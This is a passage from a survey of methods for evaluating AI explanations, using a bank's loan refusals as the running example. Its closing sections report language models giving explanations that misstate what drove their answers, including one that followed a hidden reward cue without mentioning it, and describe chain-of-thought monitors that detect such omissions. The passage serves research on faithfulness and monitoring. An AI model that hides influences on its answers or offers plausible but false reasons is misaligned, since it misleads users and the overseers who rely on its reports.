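- What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the refusal, whatever the other inputs are? (A set that guarantees the decision is called a sufficient reason.)
- If some inputs are fixed, how many of the possible applicants who match them would the model approve?

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
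|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Number of approvals | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

"Easy" means some method always finishes in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody knows such a method for the hard entries, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

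Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree's output is NP-complete, even though the whole tree is open to inspection. Each path through the tree gives a sufficient reason, but that reason may be longer than necessary. Suppose a tree first tests whether an account is new, and high debt then leads to refusal on both branches. The path for a new customer with high debt lists two conditions, but high debt alone is enough for refusal. This redundancy is easy to see in a tree with three tests, but finding it in a large tree may require comparing many branches.

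For a linear model, a computer can rank the inputs by how strongly each pushes towards refusal, take the top few, and check whether they are enough. Counting approvals is harder, because many different combinations of inputs can add up to a pass. Trees and linear models each make a different question hard to answer, so neither is simpler in every respect, and a rule that exempted both as "interpretable models" would overlook these difficulties.

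These are worst-case results, and many real models are easier to analyse. For example, Barceló and colleagues show that counting approvals for a linear model becomes manageable when the weights are small whole numbers, as in a typical credit scorecard. They do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to people. An applicant might not understand the smallest sufficient reason even if a computer can find it quickly.

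Later work has found similar obstacles. According to *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), finding a change that flips one decision is computationally hard for sets and lists of rules, even if the change involves only a few inputs. In *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), Bassan, Huang and Katz studied reasons that fix the decision with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Finding such a reason with nothing superfluous in it is hard for a single decision, even with a decision tree. It is feasible for a model's average behaviour, even with neural networks if the average is over a fixed dataset. An auditor could therefore get a guarantee about the whole model that an applicant can't always get about one refusal. Bassan and colleagues also note that researchers commonly assume smaller explanations are more meaningful. The size counts depend on the same untested assumption.

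### Stability

If an applicant corrects the income on a form by ten euros, the explanation should hardly change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure this with maximum sensitivity:

SENS_max(Φ, f, x, r) = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Φ is the explanation method, f is the model, x is the original input, and y is any input within a distance r of x. The double bars stand for a distance. The metric is the largest change in the explanation within that radius, so lower is better. If the importance of late payments falls from 0.50 to 0.30 and that of debt rises from 0.30 to 0.50 for some input within the radius, and no other input there changes the explanation more, the maximum sensitivity is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28.

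Testers cannot try every y, so they take a random sample. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses 50 samples and a radius of 0.1, while *NoiseGrad* uses 10 samples and a radius of 0.2. A larger radius can raise the score and a smaller sample can miss the worst case, so their scores are not comparable.

Definitions of stability also vary. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes one that requires similar explanations for similar cases, and another that considers only small changes in unimportant features. Under the second definition, an explanation may change when an applicant's income does, if income is an important feature.

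Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changes gets the best possible score. A bank that sent all its applicants the same four numbers would have a maximum sensitivity of zero. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested maximum and average sensitivity on their huge tree, using explanations derived from the path each input took. Both were zero, as they expected. When they used random noise as the explanations instead, neither metric showed that they were wrong.

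A model's own behaviour can also change sharply between similar cases. Suppose a credit model considers debt only when income is below 30,000 euros. For an applicant just below the line, the correct importances are 0.50 for late payments, 0.30 for debt, and 0.15 and 0.05 for the other two factors. For an applicant just above it, late payments rise to 0.80, debt falls to 0, and the other two are unchanged. These correct explanations are about 0.42 apart. If a vendor's tool never lets explanations for such close neighbours differ by more than 0.10, at least one of its two explanations must be wrong by 0.16 or more, so the tool is stable only because it is unfaithful to the model.

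*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) offers a partial remedy by comparing the relative change in the explanation with the change in the input, the model's output, or the model's internal representation of the case. A large change in the explanation then counts for less if the output or representation also changed. Comparing with outputs would not always help in the example, because the model could give both applicants the same probability of refusal for different reasons. Comparing with internal representations might help, but the tester needs access to the model's internals.

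Making explanations more stable can also make them more faithful. Yeh and colleagues averaged each explanation with those for slightly altered inputs, a technique called smoothing. On pictures of handwritten digits, this reduced the maximum sensitivity of gradient explanations from 0.86 to 0.23, and their infidelity (the squared-error measure of faithfulness) from 4.12 to 1.84. Sarpong and Commey argue that the real tension is between faithfulness at one point and average faithfulness around it. For the applicant just below the income line, a smoothed explanation would mix in reasons that apply to people above it.

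Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, extend the idea to other small changes, such as retraining the model or adding a feature that duplicates another. Their Explanation Reliability Index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance the explanation moves. If Δ is 0.28, the index is 0.78. If the bank writes the same importances as percentages and keeps the same ordinary distance measure, Δ becomes 28 and the index falls to about 0.03. A certificate that sets a minimum score would therefore also have to fix the units and the distance measure. Sengupta and colleagues say the index should complement measures of faithfulness.

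### Counting the questions a text can answer

Sovrano and Vitali (2023), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, start from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, for whom explaining means answering questions with the intention of producing understanding. Software can't easily detect an intention, so they replace it with breadth. A text has more explanatory power, in their view, the more basic questions it can answer about its subject, such as why, how, what and when. Their score, the Degree of Explainability (DoX), takes five steps:

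1. Someone lists the aspects that need explaining, such as debt and late payments.
2. The software splits the text into short clauses and finds those about each aspect.
3. It combines each aspect with each basic question, as in "Why debt?"
4. A language model rates how pertinent each clause is to each question, from 0 to 1. The software discards near-duplicates and any clause below a set threshold.
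5. It adds up the remaining ratings for each question and averages the totals over all questions and aspects.

Their worked example is a sentence stating that aspirin treats pain and inflammation because it inhibits prostaglandin production. For each of the two questions, why and how, the ratings of the clauses about aspirin add up to 1.4, so aspirin scores 1.4. Prostaglandins get 0.6 and 0.8, an average of 0.7. Pain and inflammation each get 0.4 and 0.3, which are below the example's threshold of 0.5 and count as zero. The sentence's score is the average over these four aspects, 0.525. With the threshold of 0.15 that Sovrano and Vitali recommend for their software, the low ratings would count and the sentence would score 0.70.

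In tests on a credit approval system and a heart disease predictor, removing the output of the explanation tools lowered the average DoX from 0.83 to 0.22 for credit and from 0.79 to 0.34 for heart disease. The design of the tests made a drop almost certain, because the list of aspects consisted of what the systems and their explanation tools were meant to explain.

The stronger test used two earlier user studies, with 103 people for credit and 89 students for heart disease. Some participants saw only the basic explanation, and others also had material from dozens of web pages. The extra material raised DoX from 0.50 to 7.45 for credit and from 0.17 to 8.65 for heart disease. All participants took a multiple-choice quiz, and those with the extra material did significantly better on the questions whose answers appeared only in that material (p = 0.007 for credit).

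Sovrano and Vitali write that the experiments "clearly and undoubtedly" confirmed their hypothesis that DoX measures explainability. But the correlation between DoX and quiz scores was 0.62 with a p-value of 0.38, which corresponds to about four data points, and two other correlation measures were not significant either. The studies support the more modest claim that people find more answers in a text with more relevant information.

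### Whether the score is objective

DoX is objective in the sense that the same text, settings and language model always give the same score, without anyone judging the explanation. But people still have to choose the settings and the model, and both affect the score. The basic credit explanation scored 0.50 with one language model and 0.22 with another. In the earlier experiment, which used a different list of aspects, it scored 0.83 with the first model. DoX also has no upper limit, so a bank could raise its score by attaching more relevant pages to its letter, although those pages would make the letter score worse on any measure of size.

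Sovrano and Vitali assume that the text is true. If the aspirin sentence wrongly said that the drug increases prostaglandin production, its clauses would still be about the right subject and would probably get similar ratings. The score also doesn't depend on the reader. In the heart disease study, three ways of presenting the extra material had the same DoX, although one was a document of more than 50 printed pages and the other two were interactive. A text in dense legal language could also score well, whereas a readability formula would at least take its long words and sentences into account.

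To justify their approach, Sovrano and Vitali use the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's criteria for a good explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one, as temperature replaces warmth. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, and fruitful. Carnap also wanted simplicity, but ranked it below the others. In *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021) note that truth is not one of the criteria. They turn the criteria into measures of how many relevant aspects an explanation covers and in how much detail, how clear and pertinent it is, and how useful it is for producing further explanations.

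But Carnap was describing how to judge a new concept, so his criteria apply more naturally to DoX itself. DoX is exact, since it has a formula, but it does worse on similarity because people who call an explanation good usually mean, among other things, that it is true and that they understood it. "Coverage" would be a more accurate name for what DoX measures.

Coverage is still worth checking. *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (2023) applies DoX to the documentation of online platforms in the EU to check whether it covers the required topics. An auditor with a list of those topics has good reason to look for a missing one when the score is low, but a high score is much weaker evidence. Sovrano and Vitali themselves recommend pairing DoX with a separate check of correctness and not treating it as a full substitute for user studies.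 They do not specify what score a law should require.

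## Tests of what people understand

Researchers test whether people understand a decision by giving them a task that should be hard without understanding it and scoring their answers. They mostly use one of five tasks, and people who do well on one can do badly on another.

| Test | What a participant does in the loan case | What the researcher counts as understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Says whether the model would refuse a given applicant | Predicting the model's output |
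| Counterfactual simulation | Says what the model would do if the debt were lower, or finds a change that would lead to approval | Knowing how the output depends on the inputs |
| Error detection | Picks out applications that the model has judged wrongly | Knowing where the model fails |
| Stating the rule | Writes down what the model bases its refusals on | Putting the model's logic into words |
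| Joint task | Decides on applications with the model's help | Making better decisions with the model |

Forward simulation has two versions. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) distinguishes simulatability, where participants see an explanation while they predict the model's decision, from teachability, where they learn from explanations and then predict without them. If the explanation shown with a new loan application is a rule that already settles the case, a participant can score high on simulatability just by reading it. Teachability is the relevant measure for someone wondering whether to apply again next year, because the bank will not explain its next decision until it has made it.

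Researchers also define counterfactual simulation differently. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which tests explanations of language models, defines it as predicting the output for an altered input after seeing the original input, output and explanation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) keeps Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, in which participants must find a change that alters the output, but lets them change only one attribute. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, because someone guessing between "approve" and "refuse" is right about half the time, while the chance of guessing a change that works depends on the case.

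To test whether people can state the rule an AI follows, a researcher can ask them to describe it in their own words or use a format that is easier to score, such as ratings. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) asked participants to predict an AI's decisions about old documents, then rate how relevant each feature had been (the parchment's colour, the word count and the year).

Joint performance is the least direct of these tests, since someone can make better decisions by copying an accurate model without understanding it. Baer and colleagues similarly note that when wrong explanations lowered joint performance in earlier experiments, participants may have understood less or may just have changed how much they relied on the AI.

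### Simple and transparent models

An early large study showed how much the results of these tests can differ. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights and predictions or only its predictions. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

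In the first experiment, participants looked at twelve new apartments. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. As expected, people who could see the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-input model with its weights hidden, although most would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

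The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A certifier would therefore favour showing the small model's weights if they relied on forward simulation, but hiding them if they relied on error detection.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd floor plan. In the fourth experiment they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between visible and hidden weights essentially disappeared. Visible weights also did less harm in the third experiment, where participants priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model. The problem seems to come largely from how and when people are shown the model, which is much easier to change than the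 model itself. A bank could put a similar note beside unusual loan applications.

People had the most trouble simulating the eight-input model with visible weights. This gives some support to metrics that count an explanation's parts, though the evidence comes from one task and only two model sizes.

### Do faithfulness scores predict human performance?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps from several attribution methods helped people predict the outputs of image classifiers. The study involved 1,150 people. Participants first saw heatmaps alongside a classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new images. A control group received no explanations. The study used three scenarios: a biased classifier, a task the participants did not know how to do, and a classifier that made mistakes on certain images. The heatmaps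 helped in two of the three. Faithfulness scores were a poor guide to which methods helped, and on some datasets people did worse with the methods that scored higher.

Baer and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. Nguyen and colleagues found no relation between metric scores and how well people worked with an image classifier. Kares and colleagues compared three heatmap methods using self-ratings, tests of understanding and faithfulness metrics, and got conflicting answers about which method was best.

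These results count against certifying explanations by computation alone, but they don't prove that faithfulness is irrelevant to readers. The methods' heatmaps differed in detail and complexity as well as in faithfulness, and their faithfulness scores were often close together. People can also recognise a bird in a photograph whatever the heatmap highlights.

### Faithfulness at four fixed levels

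Baer and colleagues dealt with these problems by inventing both the data and the AI. Each participant saw a series of curves made of 200 points. Each curve wandered at random, but the researchers had added a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) 30 points long. The random part produced bumps of a similar size, so the added one was hard to find by eye.

A heatmap coloured the relevant stretch of the curve but did not indicate whether to look for a peak or a valley, so participants had to work that out. To lower the faithfulness, the researchers moved the coloured stretch sideways until only 85, 70 or 55% of it overlapped with the real one. (Faithfulness here means overlap with a planted answer, so these percentages cannot be compared with scores from removal tests.)

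The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and lived in the UK or the US. The researchers assigned each person at random to one level of faithfulness. Everyone predicted how the AI would classify 20 training curves, with feedback after each, and then 20 test curves without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Faithfulness | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
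|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Accuracy was 0.146 lower at 70% faithfulness than at 100%. At 55% it was only another 0.019 lower, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 0.10 or more between 70% and 55%, which would be two extra errors in 20 trials. They take this as evidence of a threshold between 70 and 100%. The small second drop is not very surprising, because people at 70% were already close to guessing and had little room to get worse.

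What happens above 70% is also unclear. The average loss between 100 and 85% was 0.066, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017. The true effect could be zero or larger than the two-error margin. The loss from 85 to 70% was similar, at 0.081, but statistically significant. A steady decline from 100 to 70% would fit these numbers about as well as a sudden drop.

The average scores don't show how split the participants were. With fully faithful explanations, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others were near chance. With explanations that were 70% or 55% faithful, nobody got more than 15 right. Less faithful explanations seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the pattern, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Someone setting a standard would learn more from the share of readers who reach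 a given score than from the mean.

Stating the rule was harder than predicting. Only 14 of the 51 people with fully faithful explanations stated the right rule. Twelve of those 14 also predicted well, but so did nine people who described a wrong rule and two who reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to link a shape under the coloured area with a class without being able to describe the link. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since free text about an abstract curve is hard to classify. Two people coded the answers separately and agreed on 86.5% before discussing the rest.

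A refused applicant who is deciding whether to apply again mainly needs to predict the model's decision. One who wants to challenge the refusal has to state the reason for it, and a good forward simulation score is weak evidence that they could.

Every participant had some explanation, so we cannot tell from the results whether a poor explanation is worse than none. The heatmap's 55% result may mean that it drew people away from the right part of the curve, or just that it was useless. The invented AI was also very simple and always right, whereas a real credit model makes mistakes that a faithful explanation should expose.

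### Asking people whether they understood

Giving people a questionnaire is much easier than building a test, and many researchers use only questionnaires. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review by van der Waa and colleagues, who found that many studies relied heavily on ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues developed the best-known questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. They took seven attributes of explanations from the psychological literature, including sufficient detail, completeness and usefulness, and turned them into statements for people to rate. The version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) has eight statements, each rated on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".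 One is that the explanations "contain sufficient details", and another is that they help the user judge when to trust the model.

Before using such a scale, its developers should check at least two things. The first is whether the statements are about the right subject, which is called content validity. Hoffman and colleagues calculated a content validity ratio, for which experts judge whether each statement is essential:

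CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

N is the number of experts and n is the number who call the statement essential. If 15 out of 20 do, the ratio is 0.5, and if half do, it is 0.

The other check is whether people answer the statements consistently, which psychologists usually measure with Cronbach's alpha. When all the statements have similar variances, alpha depends only on their number, k, and their average correlation with each other, r:

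α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Baer and colleagues used five statements adapted from the scale, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.65 to 0.83. Even if every correlation were 0.65, alpha would be (5 × 0.65)/(1 + 4 × 0.65), or about 0.90, which most psychologists would consider excellent. But no statement had a correlation above 0.24 with forward simulation accuracy, averaged over the four groups, so the answers were only a weak guide to who could predict the AI.

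Baer and colleagues write that the scale is widely used but lacks psychometric validation. The work on content validity does not contradict them, because expert ratings are only one part of validation. Researchers also change the scale to suit their studies. *Alterfactual Explanations* used seven statements, while the content check covered nine. A bank that reports a satisfaction score of 4.1 out of 5 would have to specify which statements its customers rated.

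A newer questionnaire, the *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), began with 32 statements. Experts looked at three example explanation systems, rated each statement for relevance and clarity, and reworded those that were relevant but unclear. This is a more careful start than most questionnaires get. But the scale is meant to measure the quality of a user's experience, and even if it did so perfectly, someone who had misunderstood the decision could still get a high score.

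Zhang and colleagues list other instruments in use, including the System Causability Scale, the NASA-TLX questionnaire and scales that researchers write for a single study. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the field still has no standard procedure for evaluation with people, partly because researchers disagree about which properties to assess.

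### How far people's ratings match their test results

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of people given fully faithful explanations agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% faithfulness, where accuracy was close to guessing, 40% and 37% still agreed. Ratings and accuracy were moderately correlated (0.28 to 0.43) in the group with fully faithful explanations, but the correlations were mostly close to zero in the other groups. So the ratings were least informative when the explanations were poor, and those are the cases an auditor would want to detect.

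*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that people rate their own understanding lower once they have to apply it. Psychologists call the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. A bank could therefore raise its score by asking customers to rate their understanding before testing them, or by leaving out the test. But in one of the surveyed studies, explanations that showed a model's inner workings improved test results without significantly changing how well people thought they understood.

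*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) points out that some gap is to be expected, because people have misconceptions and don't know what they have missed. Ratings can still show whether customers find a letter confusing or want more detail. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* recommends collecting both ratings and test results, which seems right as long as nobody uses the ratings in place of the results.

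### Why results differ between studies

Explanations improve people's understanding in some experiments and not in others. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, one team found that heatmaps improved tested understanding, and another found that counterfactuals and feature importance did. Hase and Bansal tested several kinds of explanation and found a benefit only for LIME on data in tables. *Features of Explainability* (2022) warns that many studies of counterfactuals have no control group, or too few participants or test questions to be reliable. Better studies would remove some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

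Part of the variation comes from the readers. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants had trouble with the format. When asked about the rule, 23 of the 200 described only the coloured areas and did not mention the curve. Readers' knowledge of the subject also makes a difference. Baer and colleagues cite a bird identification experiment by Morrison and colleagues, in which incorrect explanations did more harm to non-experts.

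Professionals may also need to understand something different. In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who work in finance and concluded that ease of understanding decides whether staff trust and use an AI tool. They describe such users as numerate but not specialists in AI. These users typically need an explanation they can put in a file note or give to a regulator more than they need the details of a neural network. A forward simulation test would not show whether a loan officer could write that note.

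How well participants can do without the explanation depends on the task. Most people already know that a large debt makes a loan riskier, so they might predict a credit model's decisions fairly well from common sense. Baer and colleagues chose abstract curves to prevent this. Their test isolates the effect of the explanation, but their accuracy figures would not apply to loan applicants.

Training also matters. In the group with fully faithful explanations, average accuracy was clearly above chance by the seventh training curve, after six rounds of feedback. An applicant gets one letter and no feedback. Familiarity with their own finances may make up for some of that, but an experiment on curves can't show how much. A test result such as 0.690 therefore needs a description of the readers, the task and the training before it can be compared with another.

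### Language models as stand-in participants

Repeating such a test for every model, audience and letter would be expensive, so some researchers now give the questions to language models instead of people. Supporters defend this mostly on grounds of scale. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models for much larger experiments than its developers could run with people, and treats the results as an approximation that can justify a later human study.

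*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated an experiment by Celar and Byrne, with seven language models as participants. The original participants had read explanations of an AI's decisions about whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. They rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted new decisions, and said how confident they felt. The two best language models reproduced six of the nine statistical results. All seven did best on the prediction task and worst on confidence. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge that the original study may have been in the models' training data.

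Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They adapted five human studies for 14 language models and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

They compare rankings because a language model can be wrong about every score and still get the order right. For two explanations A and B, the order is safe if

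|ε(A) − ε(B)| < |μ(A) − μ(B)|

where μ is the average human score and ε is the language model's error. One of the five studies taught people about blood alcohol. Those who had counterfactual explanations later got 63.6% of the answers right, and those who had causal explanations got 61.4%. If a language model scored 25 points too high with both, it would still put counterfactuals first. If it scored 25 points too high with counterfactuals and 28 too high with causal explanations, it would get 88.6% and 89.4% and reverse the order. Differences between explanations are often this small, so the errors have to be very similar.

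The figure of 0.65 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Half of the six possible orders of three conditions correlate positively with the right one, so a random order has an even chance of suggesting partial agreement. In the blood alcohol study, eight of the 14 models got the order exactly right, when about two would by guessing. That is real evidence of agreement, but the models did a different task from the people. Because the models had probably learned the formula for blood alcohol, Kenny and colleagues gave them invented data with unnamed features.

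Agreement was highest, at 0.76, in a study where people rated how likely they were to watch a recommended film, a rating that has little to do with understanding. In the study where users tried to improve a model, average agreement was 0.57, and two recent Claude models had correlations of −0.50. On a text classification task, the language models did so well unaided that explanations could improve their performance only slightly, and Kenny and colleagues left that task out of their main analysis.

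The most serious problem with using simulated people in tests of understanding may be that they can answer more accurately than real people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) mentions earlier work by Aher and colleagues that found this "hyper-accuracy distortion". If about half the readers of an explanation fail to work out the pattern, as in Baer and colleagues' experiment, a test that uses simulated readers who always succeed will miss the main finding.

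Evidence from neighbouring fields is also discouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on tasks in which an AI agent carries out a user's requests. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people, complained less when something went wrong, and often gave higher ratings. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users made agents look worse than they were on the hardest tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), GPT-4o, an older model, did not accurately reproduce the behaviour of 30 people. None of these studies tested explanations of AI decisions, but uniform and cooperative simulated readers would be a poor substitute for loan applicants.

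*CoAX* (2026) first studied how people reason with explanations, then modelled their strategies and checked the model against a further study. The model is meant to predict how well people will do at forward simulation, including where they will go wrong. The method still requires human studies at the start, and a new audience might reason differently.

Kenny and colleagues suggest using language models to compare candidate explanations and then testing the best ones on people, rather than replacing user tests. The models are of more limited use for certification, because a certifier has to know whether enough applicants understand a letter. Even if the models rank the letters correctly, hardly anyone may understand the one ranked first.

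*UnexpectedParrots* describes a more modest use. A language model plays 50 people with different backgrounds, and the researcher reads its reasoning to see whether they all interpret a survey question as intended. A bank could check the wording of a comprehension test this way before giving it to real borrowers.

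## Measures for explanations and reasoning written by language models

A language model that makes a decision can also explain it in sentences most people find easy to read, so a loan applicant doesn't have to interpret importance figures or heatmaps. The main doubt is whether the explanation reports what drove the decision. Because the model has learned from huge amounts of human writing, it can give a plausible reason for refusing a loan whether or not that reason played any part.

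Suppose a bank's language model refuses an applicant mainly because of her postcode. It could explain this in several ways:

| Reason the model writes | Readable | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You made three late payments last year." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "You live in the north of the city." | Yes | Not to most people | Yes |
| "The geospatial covariate dominated the risk posterior." | No | Hard for her to judge | Yes |

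A satisfaction questionnaire would probably favour the first sentence, although it is the only false one. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on metrics that need no human participants. They warn that faithfulness and plausibility do not necessarily go together, and want researchers to evaluate them separately.

A model may write an explanation for the user alongside its answer. Many models also write working notes before the answer, called a chain of thought. Users often see only part of these notes. Researchers test both kinds of text with similar methods.

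### Predicting the model's other answers

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tests counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a reader can use a model's explanation to predict its answers to related questions. The reader infers an answer from the explanation, and the tester then puts the same question to the model. For example, if a model gives late payments as the reason for refusing an applicant, and that was the actual cause, it should approve the same applicant with a clean payment record. If the explanation gives the reader no basis for an inference, the question counts as unsimulatable.

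The test gives two scores:

precision = share of simulatable questions on which the model answers as the reader inferred

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of simulatable questions

Suppose the model writes that it refused an applicant because his debts exceed half of his yearly income. The tester tries four related applicants:

| Related applicant | Reader infers | Model's answer |
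|---|---|---|
| Same debts, longer in his job | Refuse | Refuse |
| Same debts, no late payments | Refuse | Approve |
| Same debts, wants a car loan | Refuse | Refuse |
| Low debts, three late payments | Nothing | Not counted |

The reader was right about two of the three simulatable cases, so precision is about 0.67. If the similarities between the three pairs are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their average is 0.7 and generality is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Both scores are needed to judge an explanation. If the model wrote only that it refuses anyone whose file matches this one in every detail, precision could be perfect, but generality would be close to zero.

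*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the test to longer texts. The reader can't predict their exact wording, so they infer a set of possible outputs from the explanation. Precision is the share of cases in which the actual output is in that set. A vague explanation would allow almost any output, so a question counts only if the explanation narrows the range considerably.

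Precision does not show how much the explanation contributed, since readers can often guess a loan decision from common sense. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have the reader predict twice, without the explanation and then with it. They call their score the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

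If the explanation raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30, which means the explanation removed 30% of the reader's mistakes. A negative score means the explanation misled the reader overall.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, with five language models as readers. They took the related cases from real datasets, and in most tests the two cases in a pair differed in one or two features. Every model's explanations improved the readers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5%, so even the best explanations left nearly two thirds of the readers' mistakes in place.

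Some explanations did harm. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five readers to the wrong prediction. Their figures, from February 2026, include these:

| Model | Highly misleading explanations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8% | 5.2–6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4% | 5.7–7.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% | 7.0–8.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.8% | 7.1–8.5% |
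| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8% | 8.0–9.5% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 15.1% | 14.1–16.2% |

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would drive straight on again.

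The wider results mostly don't suggest that models are hiding biases, though examples like these do. When models predicted people's incomes, highly misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely if the two cases differed in education, and 1.25 times as likely if they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

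To test whether any sensible explanation would help a reader as much, the researchers swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. They therefore seem to contain some information about the model that an outsider can't supply, which is good evidence that they are more than plausible stories.

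An explanation can still improve prediction without being faithful. For example, a model may rely on postcode but give income as its reason. If people in certain postcodes also tend to have low incomes, that explanation will help readers predict some of the model's answers. The NSG is also very sensitive to small changes in accuracy when readers already predict well. One extra percentage point gives an NSG of 0.20 if they start at 95% accuracy, but only about 0.03 if they start at 70%. The readers were also language models, which may follow an explanation better than a loan applicant would. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gives a test of this kind to people as well, but uses explanations from GPT-4, a much older model.

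### Testing whether the reasoning mentions a cue

Testers can also create a cause themselves and check whether the model reports it. A hint-based test works like this:

1. Ask the model a question several times and record its answers.
2. Ask again with an added cue, such as a remark that favours one answer.
3. Find the questions on which the cue changed the answers.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning gives the cue as a reason.

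Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a simple case from Anthropic. When asked for a random odd number, Claude Opus 4.6 always gave one. When they added a line of code indicating that even numbers earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They note that small changes to the prompt can alter this behaviour, so the case shows that a model can fail to mention something that influenced its answer, but not how often this happens.

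Testers need many questions and a consistent way to read the reasoning to get a rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a second language model, called a monitor, to read the chain of thought and label each answer as influenced by the cue or not. The score, g-mean², is the share of influenced answers that the monitor labels correctly multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it labels correctly. For example, shares of 0.80 and 0.90 give a score of 0.72. A monitor that labelled every answer as influenced would score zero, because it would label none of the uninfluenced answers correctly.

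A model's answers vary between runs, so a change may be due to chance. OpenAI filters out the noisiest cases and doesn't report a result if the cue had a detectable effect on fewer than 10% of the questions.

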